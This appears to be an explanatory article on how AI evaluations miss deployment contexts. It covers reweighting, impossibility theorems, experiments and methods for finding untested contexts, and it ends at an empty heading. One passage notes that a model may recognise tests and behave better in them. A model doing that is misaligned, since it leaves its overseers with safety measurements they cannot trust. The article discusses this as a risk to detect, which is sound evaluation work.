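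Doubly robust methods combine weights with an outcome model, which predicts the failure rate from the features of a use. They are called doubly robust because the estimate is accurate in large samples if either the weights or the model is correct. This works because the method corrects the model's predictions in each tested context, using the weighted difference between them and the actual results. An untested context has no results to compare, so the prediction goes into the estimate uncorrected. Sachdeva and colleagues show this by splitting the formula into its supported and unsupported parts. They also prove that when the weights are correct, the remaining bias is the sum of p(c) × (predicted rate − true rate) over the untested contexts. If p(c) is 0.05 for an untested agent, and the model predicts 3 failures per 10,000 when the true rate is 100, the overall estimate is 0.05 × 97 = 4.85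 failures per 10,000 too low.

A good model of the agent would make the doubly robust estimate good, but the chat tests can't show whether a model is good. The simplest model assumes that the agent fails about as often as the chats. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that there is no serious reason to believe simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Manski also lists "wishful extrapolation", the use of untenable assumptions to extrapolate, among the ways researchers arrive at unjustified certainty.

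### Why effective sample size misses the gap

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², does not reveal the problem with the agent's evaluation. With half the test cases in each language, it is 0.95² / [(1.4² + 0.5²)/2], or about 82% of the actual number of cases, which most analysts would find reassuring.

The effective sample size depends only on the ratios between the tested cases' weights, because multiplying every weight by the same number multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by that number squared. If the agent grows from 5% to 50% of use while the ratio of English to Spanish chat stays the same, the weights fall to about 0.74 and 0.26, but the effective sample size is still 82%. If the company also changed its tests to match the real mix of English and Spanish chats, the effective sample size would rise to 100%, even though half of all use would be untested.

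The average weight is more informative. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight and the untested share add up to 1. In the example, the average weight is (1.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.95, which leaves 5% for the agent. A company with a complete list of contexts could read the untested share from its log. The average weight is useful when there are too many contexts to list, because computing it requires only the weights of the cases the company tested.

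This check is easy to get wrong. Rescaling the weights to average 1, as many analysts routinely do, erases the gap the check is meant to detect. The deployment shares must also include the agent's traffic. If the company calculates them from chat logs alone, the average weight will be 1 and nothing will seem to be missing. Small samples are also a problem. If the company picks the language of each test case at random, the average of 100 weights has a standard error of 0.045, almost as large as the gap. With 10,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.0045.

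### Impossibility results in domain adaptation

Machine-learning researchers have proved related results about domain adaptation, which means training a classifier on examples from one source and using it on examples from a different target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that weighting is inapplicable when the source does not cover the target, and describes such gaps in coverage as typical of many modern high-dimensional problems.

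The best-known results are in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010). Their learner has labelled examples from the source and unlabelled ones from the target, and each example has one of two possible labels. They consider three assumptions. The first is covariate shift, the counterpart of exchangeability, which means that a given input has the same label probabilities in the source and the target. The second is that the source and target inputs are close, according to a distance that depends on the family of classifiers the learner is competing with. The third is that a single classifier in that family has a low error on both source and target.

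Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift is not enough for learning to succeed when combined with only one of two other assumptions: that the source and target inputs are close, or that one classifier does well on both. For suitable source and target distributions, whatever the learning method and sample size, there is a labelling rule under which the method has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the target wrong. The theorems place mild conditions on the family of classifiers. If both of the other assumptions hold, domain adaptation can succeed even without covariate shift.

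The proof uses evenly spaced points on a line, with the source on the odd-numbered points and the target on the even-numbered ones. Two labelling rules agree on every odd point and disagree on every even point. The learner receives the same data under both rules, and any classifier's error rates on the target under the two rules add up to 100%. Covariate shift holds under both rules because the source and target share no point where their labels could conflict. Similarly, no chat result could contradict the claim that agent tests would resemble real agent use.

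The example of the odd and even points also shows that the source and target can be as close as you like, by the distance Ben-David and colleagues use, without sharing a single point. That distance only compares how much of each falls within the same intervals. Similarly, an evaluation could look very much like deployment on some overall measure and still leave out a context.

These theorems differ from the argument about failure rates in three ways. They concern learning a classifier, whereas an evaluation measures an existing system. The error of one half arises because the whole target is untested, while in the chatbot example the uncertainty is limited to 5% of use. The theorems also don't strictly require a positivity violation. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples still work if every missing point gets a very small probability. Unlimited data would then include every point,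 but a sample of realistic size could still miss nearly all of the previously missing points.

They also give two examples, one where reweighting helps and one where it does great harm. In both, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where they are 0. The learner must choose a cut-off and label everything below it 1 and everything above it 0. The best cut-off on the source is 0.7. The target contains only inputs above 0.9. If their labels are 1, as in the source, the unweighted classifier gets all of them wrong and the reweighted one gets them all right. If their labels are 0, the reverse happens. Positivity holds in both cases because the source covers the target, but the second case violates the covariate shift assumption, since the same inputs have different labels in the source and target. The learner has no target labels, so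 it can't tell which case it is in.

Other impossibility results have different causes. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, describe one in which the learner has plenty of labelled source data but uses no unlabelled data from the target. The learner fails because it has no information about which inputs the target contains, even though the source includes them all. An AI company would be in a similar position if it had thorough tests but no deployment log. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Enough data would overcome that problem.

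*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) partly answers the common criticism that such theorems focus on the worst case. Its theorem assumes that the learner has unlimited source data and that the best prediction for any given input is the same in the source and the target. The learner uses the source data to choose a representation, a way of summarising each input before classifying it. For every target outside the source's coverage on which the chosen representation does better than one that ignores the input completely, there are many on which it does worse. Bad cases are therefore common among the possible targets, though the theorem doesn't establish how likely any of them is in practice.

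Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, analyse average error instead of worst-case error. They start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible worlds before any data is seen, and derive the method with the lowest average error. Even with unlimited data, the learner observes the labelling rule only on inputs that the source covers. Its predictions for other inputs depend on the prior, which the data can update only to the extent that the prior links those inputs to covered ones.

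The chatbot company could do the same. If it believes the agent fails 50 times in 10,000 uses on average, its best estimate of the overall rate is 1.2 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.7 per 10,000. Further chat tests would change the agent's part of that estimate only if the company also believes that an agent built on a safer chatbot is likely to be safer, and the company can't check that belief with chat tests.

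## Experiments on weighting and its alternatives when part of the target is missing

Researchers can study the chatbot company's problem using cases where they already know the answer. They remove a group from a data set or a simulated population, apply several methods to what remains, and compare each estimate with the known answer.

### A trial without its women

The home-testing trial from the first section follows this design. The original trial, *Internet-accessed sexually transmitted infection (e-STI) testing and results service*, enrolled 2,063 people, and offering home kits raised testing in every group. Among the 1,016 men whom Zivich and colleagues kept, 53% of those texted about home kits took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those texted about walk-in clinics. The full trial, which included women, provided the benchmark for the clinic, where 57% of patients are women.

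They compared three approaches. The first limits the claim to the clinic's men. This gives a valid answer to a smaller question, but the clinic still has to decide which text to send to women. The second adjusts only for age and not gender, which amounts to using men's results for women of the same age. The third keeps the statistical model fitted to the men and adds two numbers from outside the trial: how much the testing rate without the kits differs between women and men, and how much the kits' effect differs between them.

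Both simpler approaches overestimated the benefit for the clinic, because the kits worked better for men. In the full data, the kits' odds ratio for women was about half that for men. When Zivich and colleagues took the two outside numbers from the full trial, the third approach nearly reproduced the benchmark, but with less precision. When they reversed the signs of those numbers, this approach also overestimated the benefit.

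They also ran a simulation based on the trial, with 1,000 men in the study and a clinic where two-thirds of patients are women. The true effect was 21.7 percentage points. The table shows averages over 2,000 runs, in percentage points except for the last column.

| Approach | Average error | Width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim to men | +10.6 | 11.2 | 4% |
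| Drop gender | +10.6 | 11.2 | 4% |
| Outside model, accurate | −0.2 | 16.8 | 98% |
| Outside model, wide range around "no difference" | +7.8 | 43.0 | 100% |
| Outside model, signs reversed | +20.5 | 16.3 | 0% |

The first row is a little unfair because it judges an estimate for men against the true effect for everyone. But it measures the error a reader makes by taking the men's result as the clinic's. The intervals contained the true effect 28% of the time with 500 men but only 4% of the time with 1,000, because the larger sample narrowed them around the wrong value.

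The results depended almost entirely on the outside model, since an accurate one removed the error and one that had the direction wrong doubled it. The accurate model's numbers came from a second simulated trial of 2,000 people that included women, and in the real-data comparison they came from the women the researchers had removed. The experiment therefore shows that good information about a missing group can repair the estimate, but not that experts usually have such information. Zivich and colleagues suggest looking for it in other trials, observational studies and structured panels of experts.

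The wide range is a compromise for people who know little. It allowed the kits to work much better or much worse for women, and its intervals were 43 points wide but always contained the true value. With no assumption, the interval would be about 133 points wide, because the effect on women could be anything from −100 to +100 points. A vague assumption can therefore be useful if it is broad enough to include the right answer.

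Zivich and colleagues point out that dropping gender is equivalent to inventing numbers for women and setting both to exactly zero, although it looks more cautious. "Complexity of implementation is often confused with strength of assumptions," they write. Rescaling the chat weights makes the same kind of assumption about the agent.

### Trying a range of assumptions

An analyst with no outside numbers can try many values for the effect in the missing part of the target and see whether the conclusion changes. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, divide the target into people who could not have entered the study, people who were very unlikely to, and everyone else. They estimate the effect for the last group by weighting, then multiply it by a chosen factor to get the effect in each of the other two.

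Lu and Basu's example is a trial in which 74% of patients on methadone completed treatment for opioid addiction, compared with 46% on buprenorphine. The target population is 166,270 Americans in treatment. The trial excluded about 2% of them, nearly all pregnant women, and another 8% resembled very few trial participants. For the remaining 90%, methadone raised completion by 24.9 percentage points. Lu and Basu varied the factor from −4 to 4, and methadone still had the higher completion rate for the whole population.

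That conclusion needs almost no assumption, because the effect is large and is in doubt for only a tenth of the population. A factor of −4 means that methadone lowers completion by almost 100 points in the missing groups, which is as bad as it could be. Even then, the overall effect is about 12 points in methadone's favour.

The same factors would mislead the chatbot company. Chats fail an average of 1.26 times in 10,000 uses. If the company assumes the agent fails 4 times as often, it estimates about 5 failures in 10,000 for the agent and 1.45 in 10,000 overall. But if the agent actually fails once in 100 uses, the correct factor is 79. When failures are rare, even a range of factors that seems wide can fall far short of the true one.

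Lu and Basu also tested their method in simulations, where its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 90% to 94% of the time. But they gave the method the correct factors, so the simulations tested the calculation of the intervals and not whether anyone could guess the factors.

Some missing contexts lie further along a scale that the tests partly cover, but the test results alone don't determine how to extrapolate to them. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) considers HIV trials that admit only patients above or below a certain immune-cell count. Even if researchers knew exactly how the treatment effect varied with cell count among the admitted patients, it could vary in many different ways beyond the cut-off.

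Suppose the chatbot company tests conversations of up to 20 messages, but some real ones reach 200. If the failure rate rises slowly over the first 20 messages, it might then keep rising at the same pace, level off, or jump once the chatbot loses track of its early instructions. More tests of short conversations would make the first part of the curve more precise but wouldn't show which of these happens. An outside model can help only if the true curve is among those it allows.

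### Choosing a system from an incomplete log

Sachdeva and colleagues compared several remedies on a related task, choosing a good new system using an old system's log. In one experiment, the system saw a picture and picked one of ten labels, and the log recorded only whether that label was right. To create gaps, they set the old system's probability to zero for every label it would have picked less than 1% of the time. They knew the correct label for each picture, so they could score any new system. A second experiment used credit-card data.

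Plain weighting led to worse choices of system as the gaps grew. The choices were much worse still when the researchers shifted the scores from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, because plain weighting counts missing scores as zero, which was now the best possible score instead of the worst.

Forbidding every action without data removed the bias but produced poor systems. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that the ban often ruled out the best action. They also tried giving these actions the worst possible score. This tended to work better than the ban but usually worse than predicting the missing scores from the recorded ones. For the chatbot company, the worst-score rule would mean counting every use of the agent as a failure.

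Predicting the missing scores worked well when the prediction model was good. The doubly robust method was among the best on both data sets. But when the researchers trained the prediction model on fewer and fewer features, every method that relied on it got substantially worse.

The recommended remedy limits how often the new system may choose actions that lack data. It also did well on both data sets, and it needs no prediction model. On the image data, the systems it chose were right about 88% of the time when 43% of the old system's possible actions lacked data, and about 85% of the time when 81% did.

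The chatbot company can't tell customers what to type, but it can limit who gets the agent. If it limited access so that the agent made up 0.1% of use instead of 5%, even an agent that failed every time would add only 10 failures per 10,000 uses instead of 500. A limited release reduces the untested share of use and requires no assumptions about the agent. It doesn't measure the agent's failure rate, and the protection ends when the company opens the agent to everyone.

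These experiments scored the systems that each method chose, and a method can choose a good system even when its estimates are inaccurate. On the credit-card data, the prediction model seemed better at ranking actions than at predicting their scores. A safety evaluation usually has to report the agent's failure rate, so a good result in these experiments is only weak evidence that a method would estimate that rate well.

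### Reweighting the responses of language models

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested weighting on language models. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five "policies", each a model with its instructions. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a policy meant to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-5 scored every response for quality, and these scores served as the hidden answer.

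The experiment tested whether the base policy's responses alone were enough to estimate how good the other policies were. Each response is weighted by its probability under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the base policy. These weights become extreme because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the evaluated policy gives each word of a 100-word response a probability 10% higher than the base policy does, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

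For the three policies that differed from the base, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual number of responses. Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised the weights by replacing each with a smoother one based on a cheap automatic quality score, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%. They had expected this to be enough, but when they used the stabilised weights to judge which of two policies was better, they were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

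Stabilising makes the weights more equal but adds no responses. In the extreme case, every weight is one, the effective sample size is 100%, and the estimate for every policy is the base policy's average. An estimate close to that average has a small error for any policy of similar quality, but it can't show which policy is better. That may be why the stabilised estimates had a small typical error, about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 (excluding the unhelpful policy), but couldn't rank the policies.

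Unlike the chatbot company's gap, this one was in the responses rather than the requests. All five policies answered the same prompts, but the log had too few of the responses that the other policies tend to write. Coverage was also low rather than zero. Landesberg and Narayan defined a region containing 90% of a policy's own responses and measured the share of the base policy's responses that fell inside it. That share was between 19% and 49% for the three differing policies, below the 70% minimum they recommend for relying on logged responses.

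When coverage is low but not zero, a wide interval can at least show that the estimate is uncertain. The 95% intervals from the stabilised weights were wide and contained the right value 99% of the time. In the men-only simulation, which had no coverage of women, the intervals were narrow and contained the right value 4% of the time. An interval can reflect the variance added by having few cases from a context, but having no cases biases the estimate without adding variance.

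Low coverage probably wasn't the only cause of the poor rankings. The copy of the base policy with a new random seed should have had an effective sample size near 100%, but it had 26% before stabilising, so the response probabilities were unreliable too. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't cleanly separate the two causes. The experiment is good evidence that rankings can be useless even when the effective sample size is high, but weaker evidence about how much low coverage alone contributes.

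A newer method, presented in *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), avoids these probabilities. It gives more weight to human-rated responses that are close in meaning to the new model's, and uses the weighted ratings to correct an automatic grader. In a simulated example with little overlap, ordinary probability ratios were close to zero for most of the rated cases, so weighting by them barely corrected the grader. The new method had the lowest average error of those compared.

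The method gains this accuracy by assuming that the grader makes similar errors on responses with similar meanings. This is plausible for two models answering the same question, the setting Xiang and colleagues study, but it would be risky for the agent. The method would give weight to the chat nearest to "delete last year's invoices" even if that chat were only a conversation about how to delete invoices, in which the chatbot can't delete anything.

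### How far a simulated answer carries over

The size of the errors in these experiments depends on what the researchers hid. Zivich and colleagues simulated kits that were less effective for women than for men. If the kits had been equally effective for both, dropping gender would have caused no error, and if they had been more effective for women, the estimated benefit would have been too low. The chatbot company therefore can't use the 10.6-point error to work out how wrong its own estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

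The way researchers create a gap can also favour some methods. Sachdeva and colleagues removed the labels that a trained system rarely picked, most of which were presumably wrong. This gives an advantage to methods that stay close to that system's choices. The advantage would be smaller if the labels had been removed regardless of whether they were right.

Hidden groups also tend to resemble the rest of the data more than data from a new product feature would. The women Zivich and colleagues removed had joined the same trial as the men and received the same text messages. The agent can delete a file, which no chat can do, so it may fail in ways that never appeared in the chat tests.

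A simulation can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, and a single bad result can show that the method isn't safe in general. But simulations can't show which simulated world matches the real one. If the company simulates one agent that fails as often as the chats and another that fails 79 times as often, it learns how each method would perform in both cases, but not which agent it has built.

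### Testing the missing context directly

*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared the remedy recommended by Sachdeva and colleagues with methods that can try the missing actions. The experiments varied the share of actions without data from 0% to 80%, in a simulation and on three data sets of letters, digits and satellite images. The methods that collected new data did better at every level.

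The log-only method also came last when no actions were missing, so the missing actions can't explain all of its disadvantage, and the comparison doesn't isolate the value of new tests. Tran-The and colleagues also found that old data can reduce the number of new trials needed. When they already had good estimates for 12 of the 20 actions in the simulation, their best method needed about a fifth as many new trials as one that started with no estimates. They created those estimates by adding small errors to the true values, though, so a real log might save fewer trials.

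Landesberg and Narayan got a similar result with language models. They had each policy answer the prompts, so they didn't need to reweight old responses. They scored the new responses with a cheap automatic judge calibrated against GPT-5's scores on a sample of the base policy's responses. This method ranked pairs of policies correctly 94% of the time, and adding the reweighted old responses didn't improve the rankings.

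Using the cheap judge reintroduces the assumption that a calibration based on one policy's responses also suits another's. Landesberg and Narayan checked this by comparing the judge's calibrated scores with GPT-5's for each policy. Three policies passed, but the calibrated scores for the unhelpful policy were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend 50 to 200 expensive scores per policy for this check. A few results from the new context can thus reveal a bad assumption that no amount of data from the old context would reveal.

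The chatbot company gains the most from its first few agent tests. The limits in the table hold with 95% confidence, assuming that the company draws tasks independently and at random from real agent use, finds no failures, and knows the chat failure rates exactly.

| Agent tests without a failure | Upper limit on the agent's failure rate | Upper limit on the overall rate, per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
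| 0 | 100% | 501.2 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 30.3 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.7 |

With 3,000 failure-free tests, the agent fails at most about once in 1,000 uses. The agent makes up 5% of use, so it adds at most about 0.5 failures per 10,000 uses to the 1.2 from the chats.

If the agent fails once in 100 uses, the company would almost certainly find out. It would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first 300 tests and would expect about 30 in 3,000. Thirty failures would put the overall rate between about 4.6 and 8.3 per 10,000, a much worse result for the product but a usable estimate.

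These figures apply only to tasks like those the company samples. If its staff make up 3,000 tasks with tidy folders and clear instructions, finding no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for tasks of that kind. Before launch the company has no real use to sample, so it would have to rely on written tasks or a small trial release, then repeat the tests once customers' own tasks were available. It also has to know that customers are using the agent in a particular way, which is easy for a feature it launched and harder for a language or habit that nobody on its staff has noticed.

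## Methods for finding deployment contexts that evaluations lack

The chatbot company has to compare its deployment log with its evaluation set to find a gap that nobody on its staff has noticed. The simplest comparison is a table of counts. Most automated methods make this comparison when there are too many features to tabulate, or when nobody knows which features to list.

### Counting uses and tests in each context

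The company can build the table in five steps:

1. List the features of a use that could affect the failure rate.
2. Write rules for labelling each feature, and apply the same rules to log entries and test cases.
3. Count the log entries and test cases with each combination of labels.
4. List the combinations that have log entries but no test cases.
5. Add up those combinations' shares of the log. The total is u, the untested share.

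Suppose the company has since added file-editing tests to its evaluation set, which again has 1,000 cases. The company labels these cases and a random sample of 10,000 log entries by language and tool.

| | Chat only | File editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,000 uses, 500 tests | 1,200 uses, 300 tests | 7,200 uses, 800 tests |
| Spanish | 2,300 uses, 200 tests | 500 uses, 0 tests | 2,800 uses, 200 tests |
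| Total | 8,300 uses, 700 tests | 1,700 uses, 300 tests | 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests |

No test involves editing files in Spanish, but 500 of the 10,000 uses do, so u is 5%. The company would miss this gap if it checked one feature at a time, because 200 tests are in Spanish and 300 involve file editing.

Software testers have a formal version of this check. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues proposed comparing data sets by the combinations of features they contain. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a score for this comparison, which is the share of combinations in one data set that are absent from the other. The company's score is 0 for single features, because every language and every tool has tests. It is 0.25 for pairs, because one of the four language-tool pairs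 has no tests. The score counts a combination once whether it makes up 5% of use or 0.005%, so it can't replace u in the limits on the failure rate. But the company can compute it before launch from a list of the combinations its product allows.

When a log has millions of entries, a language model usually has to label them. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language models to find questions about digital security and privacy in WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million chatbot conversations. Two researchers wrote the rules and independently labelled 1,325 prompts, agreeing on 83% before they discussed the rest. Two language models then applied the rules to 1.7 million prompts, and a third broke ties. On 500 other prompts that the researchers had labelled, the models found 86% of the relevant ones, and 98% of the prompts they flagged were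 relevant.

The 98% may not hold for the full collection. Relevant prompts made up 15% of the 500, but the models flagged fewer than 1% of the 1.7 million. The figures imply about one false alarm among 426 irrelevant prompts. At that rate, 1.7 million prompts would produce about 4,000 false alarms among the 14,727 flagged. The real number is probably lower, because the researchers chose the 500 with a keyword search, which made the irrelevant prompts in that sample harder to tell from the relevant ones.

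A few such errors could hide the gap in the company's table. If the labeller mislabels two of the 200 Spanish chat tests as file editing, the empty cell gets two tests and u falls from 5% to zero. The company can prevent this by having someone read every test in a nearly empty cell.

### Choosing the features

The value of u depends on which features the company uses to define contexts. If it uses only language or only tool, u is zero. If it uses both, u is 5%. If it also uses the exact wording of each request, u is close to 100%, because customers almost never type exactly what a tester typed. Splitting a context can never lower u, since a test in a narrow context also belongs to every broader context that contains it. A company can therefore get a low figure by using coarse labels, and a critic can get a high one by adding features, so u means little unless the company publishes the feature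 list with it.

The labels on public tests are often too coarse to show which uses are missing. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this problem. Someone describes a use in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample test questions for it. The tool then retrieves the items closest in meaning from more than 20 benchmark suites, and a language model removes the obviously irrelevant ones. Changing "programming in Python" to "programming in Go" sharply reduces the number of relevant items, although both would be labeled "programming".

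A search like this can also miss existing tests. An automatic grader rated 89% of the top 20 results at least partly relevant for broad topics such as law, but only 56% for specific applications such as winter gardening tips. On the broad topics, the tool found 42% of the matching items, a figure Diddee and colleagues consider conservative because the topics overlapped. If a search finds few tests, that is a reason to search again in different words before concluding that there is a gap. The tool also can't reveal gaps for uses that nobody thinks to search for.

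Fine labels cause the opposite problem by making nearly all of deployment look thinly covered. Suppose each of many unrelated yes-or-no features is "yes" for 55% of deployment log entries and 45% of test cases. No single feature is close to missing from the tests. Yet someone could guess correctly whether a case came from the log or the tests 55% of the time using one feature, about 84% using 100, and 99.9% using 1,000. With 1,000 features, almost every log entry has a combination that is far more common in the log than in the tests.

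D'Amour and colleagues describe how to avoid this problem by requiring overlap only in a summary of the features that includes everything affecting the outcome. If only three of the 1,000 features affect failure, the company can ignore the other 997, but it must first identify those three.

It is sensible to start with tools, because they change what the system can do. Customer complaints and past incidents suggest other features. If it is unclear whether a feature matters, the company can write pairs of tests that differ only in that feature. For example, it could translate its 300 English file-editing tasks into Spanish. If 30 fail in English and 32 in Spanish, that is some evidence for treating the two languages as one context. If none fails in either language, the company learns less, because the failure rate in each could still be as high as 1%.

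### Training a classifier to separate logs from tests

A company can use a classifier to look for differences between its deployment logs and its test cases without defining the contexts first. It takes equal numbers of log entries and test cases and trains a model on some of them to predict which source each came from. It then uses the model to estimate the probability that each remaining case came from the log. Log entries with a probability near 1 look unlike the tests, and staff can read them to find out what they have in common.

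*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* uses this kind of classifier to check whether simulated consumers resemble a firm's customers. The paper turns the classifier's probabilities into weights and advises against using the simulated consumers if the effective sample size is below 1% of their actual number. But the effective sample size can be misleadingly high when the two groups barely overlap, for example if every case gets about the same tiny weight. The paper therefore also checks the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random case from one group a higher score than a random case from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If the AUC is above 0.95, the paper advises against using the simulated consumers, regardless of the effective sample size.

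These thresholds detect groups that hardly overlap, but they would miss a gap like the company's. Suppose 5% of use is in an untested context and the tests match the other 95% exactly. The best possible classifier identifies the 5% with certainty but does no better than chance on the rest, so its AUC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. An AUC this low suggests almost perfect overlap, yet a 5% gap is large enough to make the upper limit on a rare failure nearly useless. The company should look at the log entries with the highest scores even when the AUC is close to 0.5.

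A high AUC can also be a false alarm. Customers make typing mistakes and paste in half a document, while testers tend to write complete sentences. A classifier might separate customers' prompts from testers' prompts almost perfectly by punctuation, even if the tests cover every task that customers bring.

D'Amour and colleagues prove that if every case has at least a probability η of coming from each source, no classifier can identify the source correctly more than 1 − η of the time. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, then some cases must have at most about a 1% chance of coming from one of the sources. Another of their results implies that at most 20% of cases can then have at least a 5% chance of coming from each source. A company that kept only these cases would discard at least 80% of its data. This would have no benefit if the sources differed only in punctuation and punctuation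 didn't affect failures.

Style matters if it changes the failure rate, for example because a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks models whether a conversation is an evaluation. To see how much of the separation between tests and deployment comes from style, the company can train a second classifier on short descriptions of each task instead of the original text. If accuracy falls from 99% to 55%, most of the difference was in something the descriptions left out. The company can then rewrite some of its tests the way customers write and see whether the failure rate changes.

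### Describing gaps with decision trees

Reading high-scoring log entries one by one is slow, and a score doesn't show which features made an entry unusual. *A discriminative approach for finding and characterizing positivity violations using decision trees* (Karavani, Bak and Shimoni, 2019) uses a classifier that produces readable rules. The method was designed to compare treated and untreated patients, but it works the same way for logs and tests. The algorithm finds the question that best separates log entries from tests, such as "Can the system edit files?", then repeats this within each resulting group. The answers leading to each final group, or leaf, form its rule. A leaf with log entries but no tests is a possible gap, and its rule might be "file editing, in Spanish".

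In an artificial example, two groups of points overlap everywhere except where both features are positive, a region that contains only one of the groups. Neither feature alone reveals the gap, but the decision tree finds it. On real data about quitting smoking and weight gain, the method found no consistent gap. Neither example measures how often a tree misses a gap.

A decision tree with no limit on splits will eventually put every case in its own leaf, so every case looks uncovered. Karavani and colleagues limit this by choosing the tree settings that best predict the source of held-out cases. They also train many trees on random resamples of the data and count how often each case ends up in a one-source leaf. If few trees put a case in such a leaf, the gap is probably a fluke. Even if most do, the gap could be an accident of the original sample, so someone has to find out how it arose.

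They also calculate how likely a leaf with no tests would be if its cases were drawn at random from the pooled data. The company has ten log entries for each test, so the probability is 39% for a group of 10 cases, about 0.8% for a group of 50, and practically zero for a group of 500. Because the tree searches for lopsided groups, small leaves are weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

Positivity regression trees are a variation that fits a separate small tree to each feature, then to each pair of features. They flag any group that is large enough and contains almost no cases from one source. When the method's developers reanalysed four medical studies, they found ten suspicious groups that the original researchers had not reported, three of which had no plausible medical explanation. A single tree using all the features at once flagged only two groups across the four studies.

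By default, this method ignores groups smaller than 5% of the data and combinations of three or more features. The 500 Spanish file edits are 4.5% of the company's 11,000 cases, so the default settings would miss them. The company would have to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

### Grouping conversations by meaning

Trees need labelled features, but the company can group conversations without them by using the text itself. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups the texts whose numbers are close. The company clusters its log entries and test cases together, counts how many of each are in every cluster, and reads examples from the clusters that contain no test cases. It then uses the clusters as the contexts in the table.

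The results depend on which text the company embeds. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares real and simulated users by embedding a language model's descriptions of the user's behaviour in each conversation. When the researchers embedded the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to the real users. Raw text can also make similar cases look different, because two test items that measure the same ability may use entirely different words. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) therefore embeds short descriptions of the ability each item measures.

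*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* checked its clusters by asking 15 people to pick the odd one out in 25 sets of three behaviour descriptions. Their answers supported the clusters, and other embedding models ranked the simulators in largely the same order. These results are good evidence that the clusters make sense to people, but not that they separate cases with different failure rates. For example, "Delete last year's invoices" has the same embedding whether or not the chatbot can delete anything. The company should therefore record the available tools separately and cluster the conversations for each tool.

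The company also has to choose the number of clusters, which raises the same problem as choosing how coarse or fine to make labels. With 20 clusters, Spanish file editing may fall into a large cluster about documents that has plenty of tests, which would hide the fact that it has none of its own. If there are 5,000 clusters and 1,000 tests, at least 4,000 clusters will have no test.

A single measure of the distance between two sets of embeddings avoids that choice, but it doesn't show which contexts are missing or which tests to write. Kaur calculated such distances for AdvBench, HarmBench and real user queries. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020).

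### Checking coverage of a model's internal concepts

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) look for gaps using a model's internal activity instead of the text. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into thousands of components that each tend to respond to one concept. Every component has a short description, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

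One method runs each benchmark's items through the model and measures how strongly each concept responds, averaged over the words in the item. It divides each concept's total by the average for all concepts in that benchmark, so a score of 1 means average coverage. It then averages each concept's scores across benchmarks and counts the concept as missing if the result is close to zero.

For Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts, or about 1%, were missing from all ten benchmarks tested. They included "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and concepts about regulatory compliance. Nine of the benchmarks each lacked at least 30% of the concepts, but many of these gaps may not matter, because a language model judged that no more than 34.5% of the concepts were relevant to any one benchmark.

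Using this method, Bohacek and colleagues found that computer security was among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a collection of software-repair tasks. This is consistent with what was already known about the test, since none of the twelve projects that supplied its tasks is a security project. The scores changed little when they repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the items.

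The method can't detect a concept that the model doesn't represent. If a small model has no separate concept for Catalan legal terms, the method won't reveal that the tests omit them. A concept can also activate on an item that doesn't test it, such as a maths problem that mentions a file.

More importantly for positivity, Bohacek and colleagues compare benchmarks with a list of concepts rather than with deployment. A missing concept is a positivity violation only if it occurs in deployment and affects the failure rate. The chatbot company could run its log through the same autoencoder and look for concepts that appear in the log but not in the tests. Checking one concept at a time would still miss Spanish file editing, because the tests include Spanish and file editing separately.

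### What deployment logs leave out

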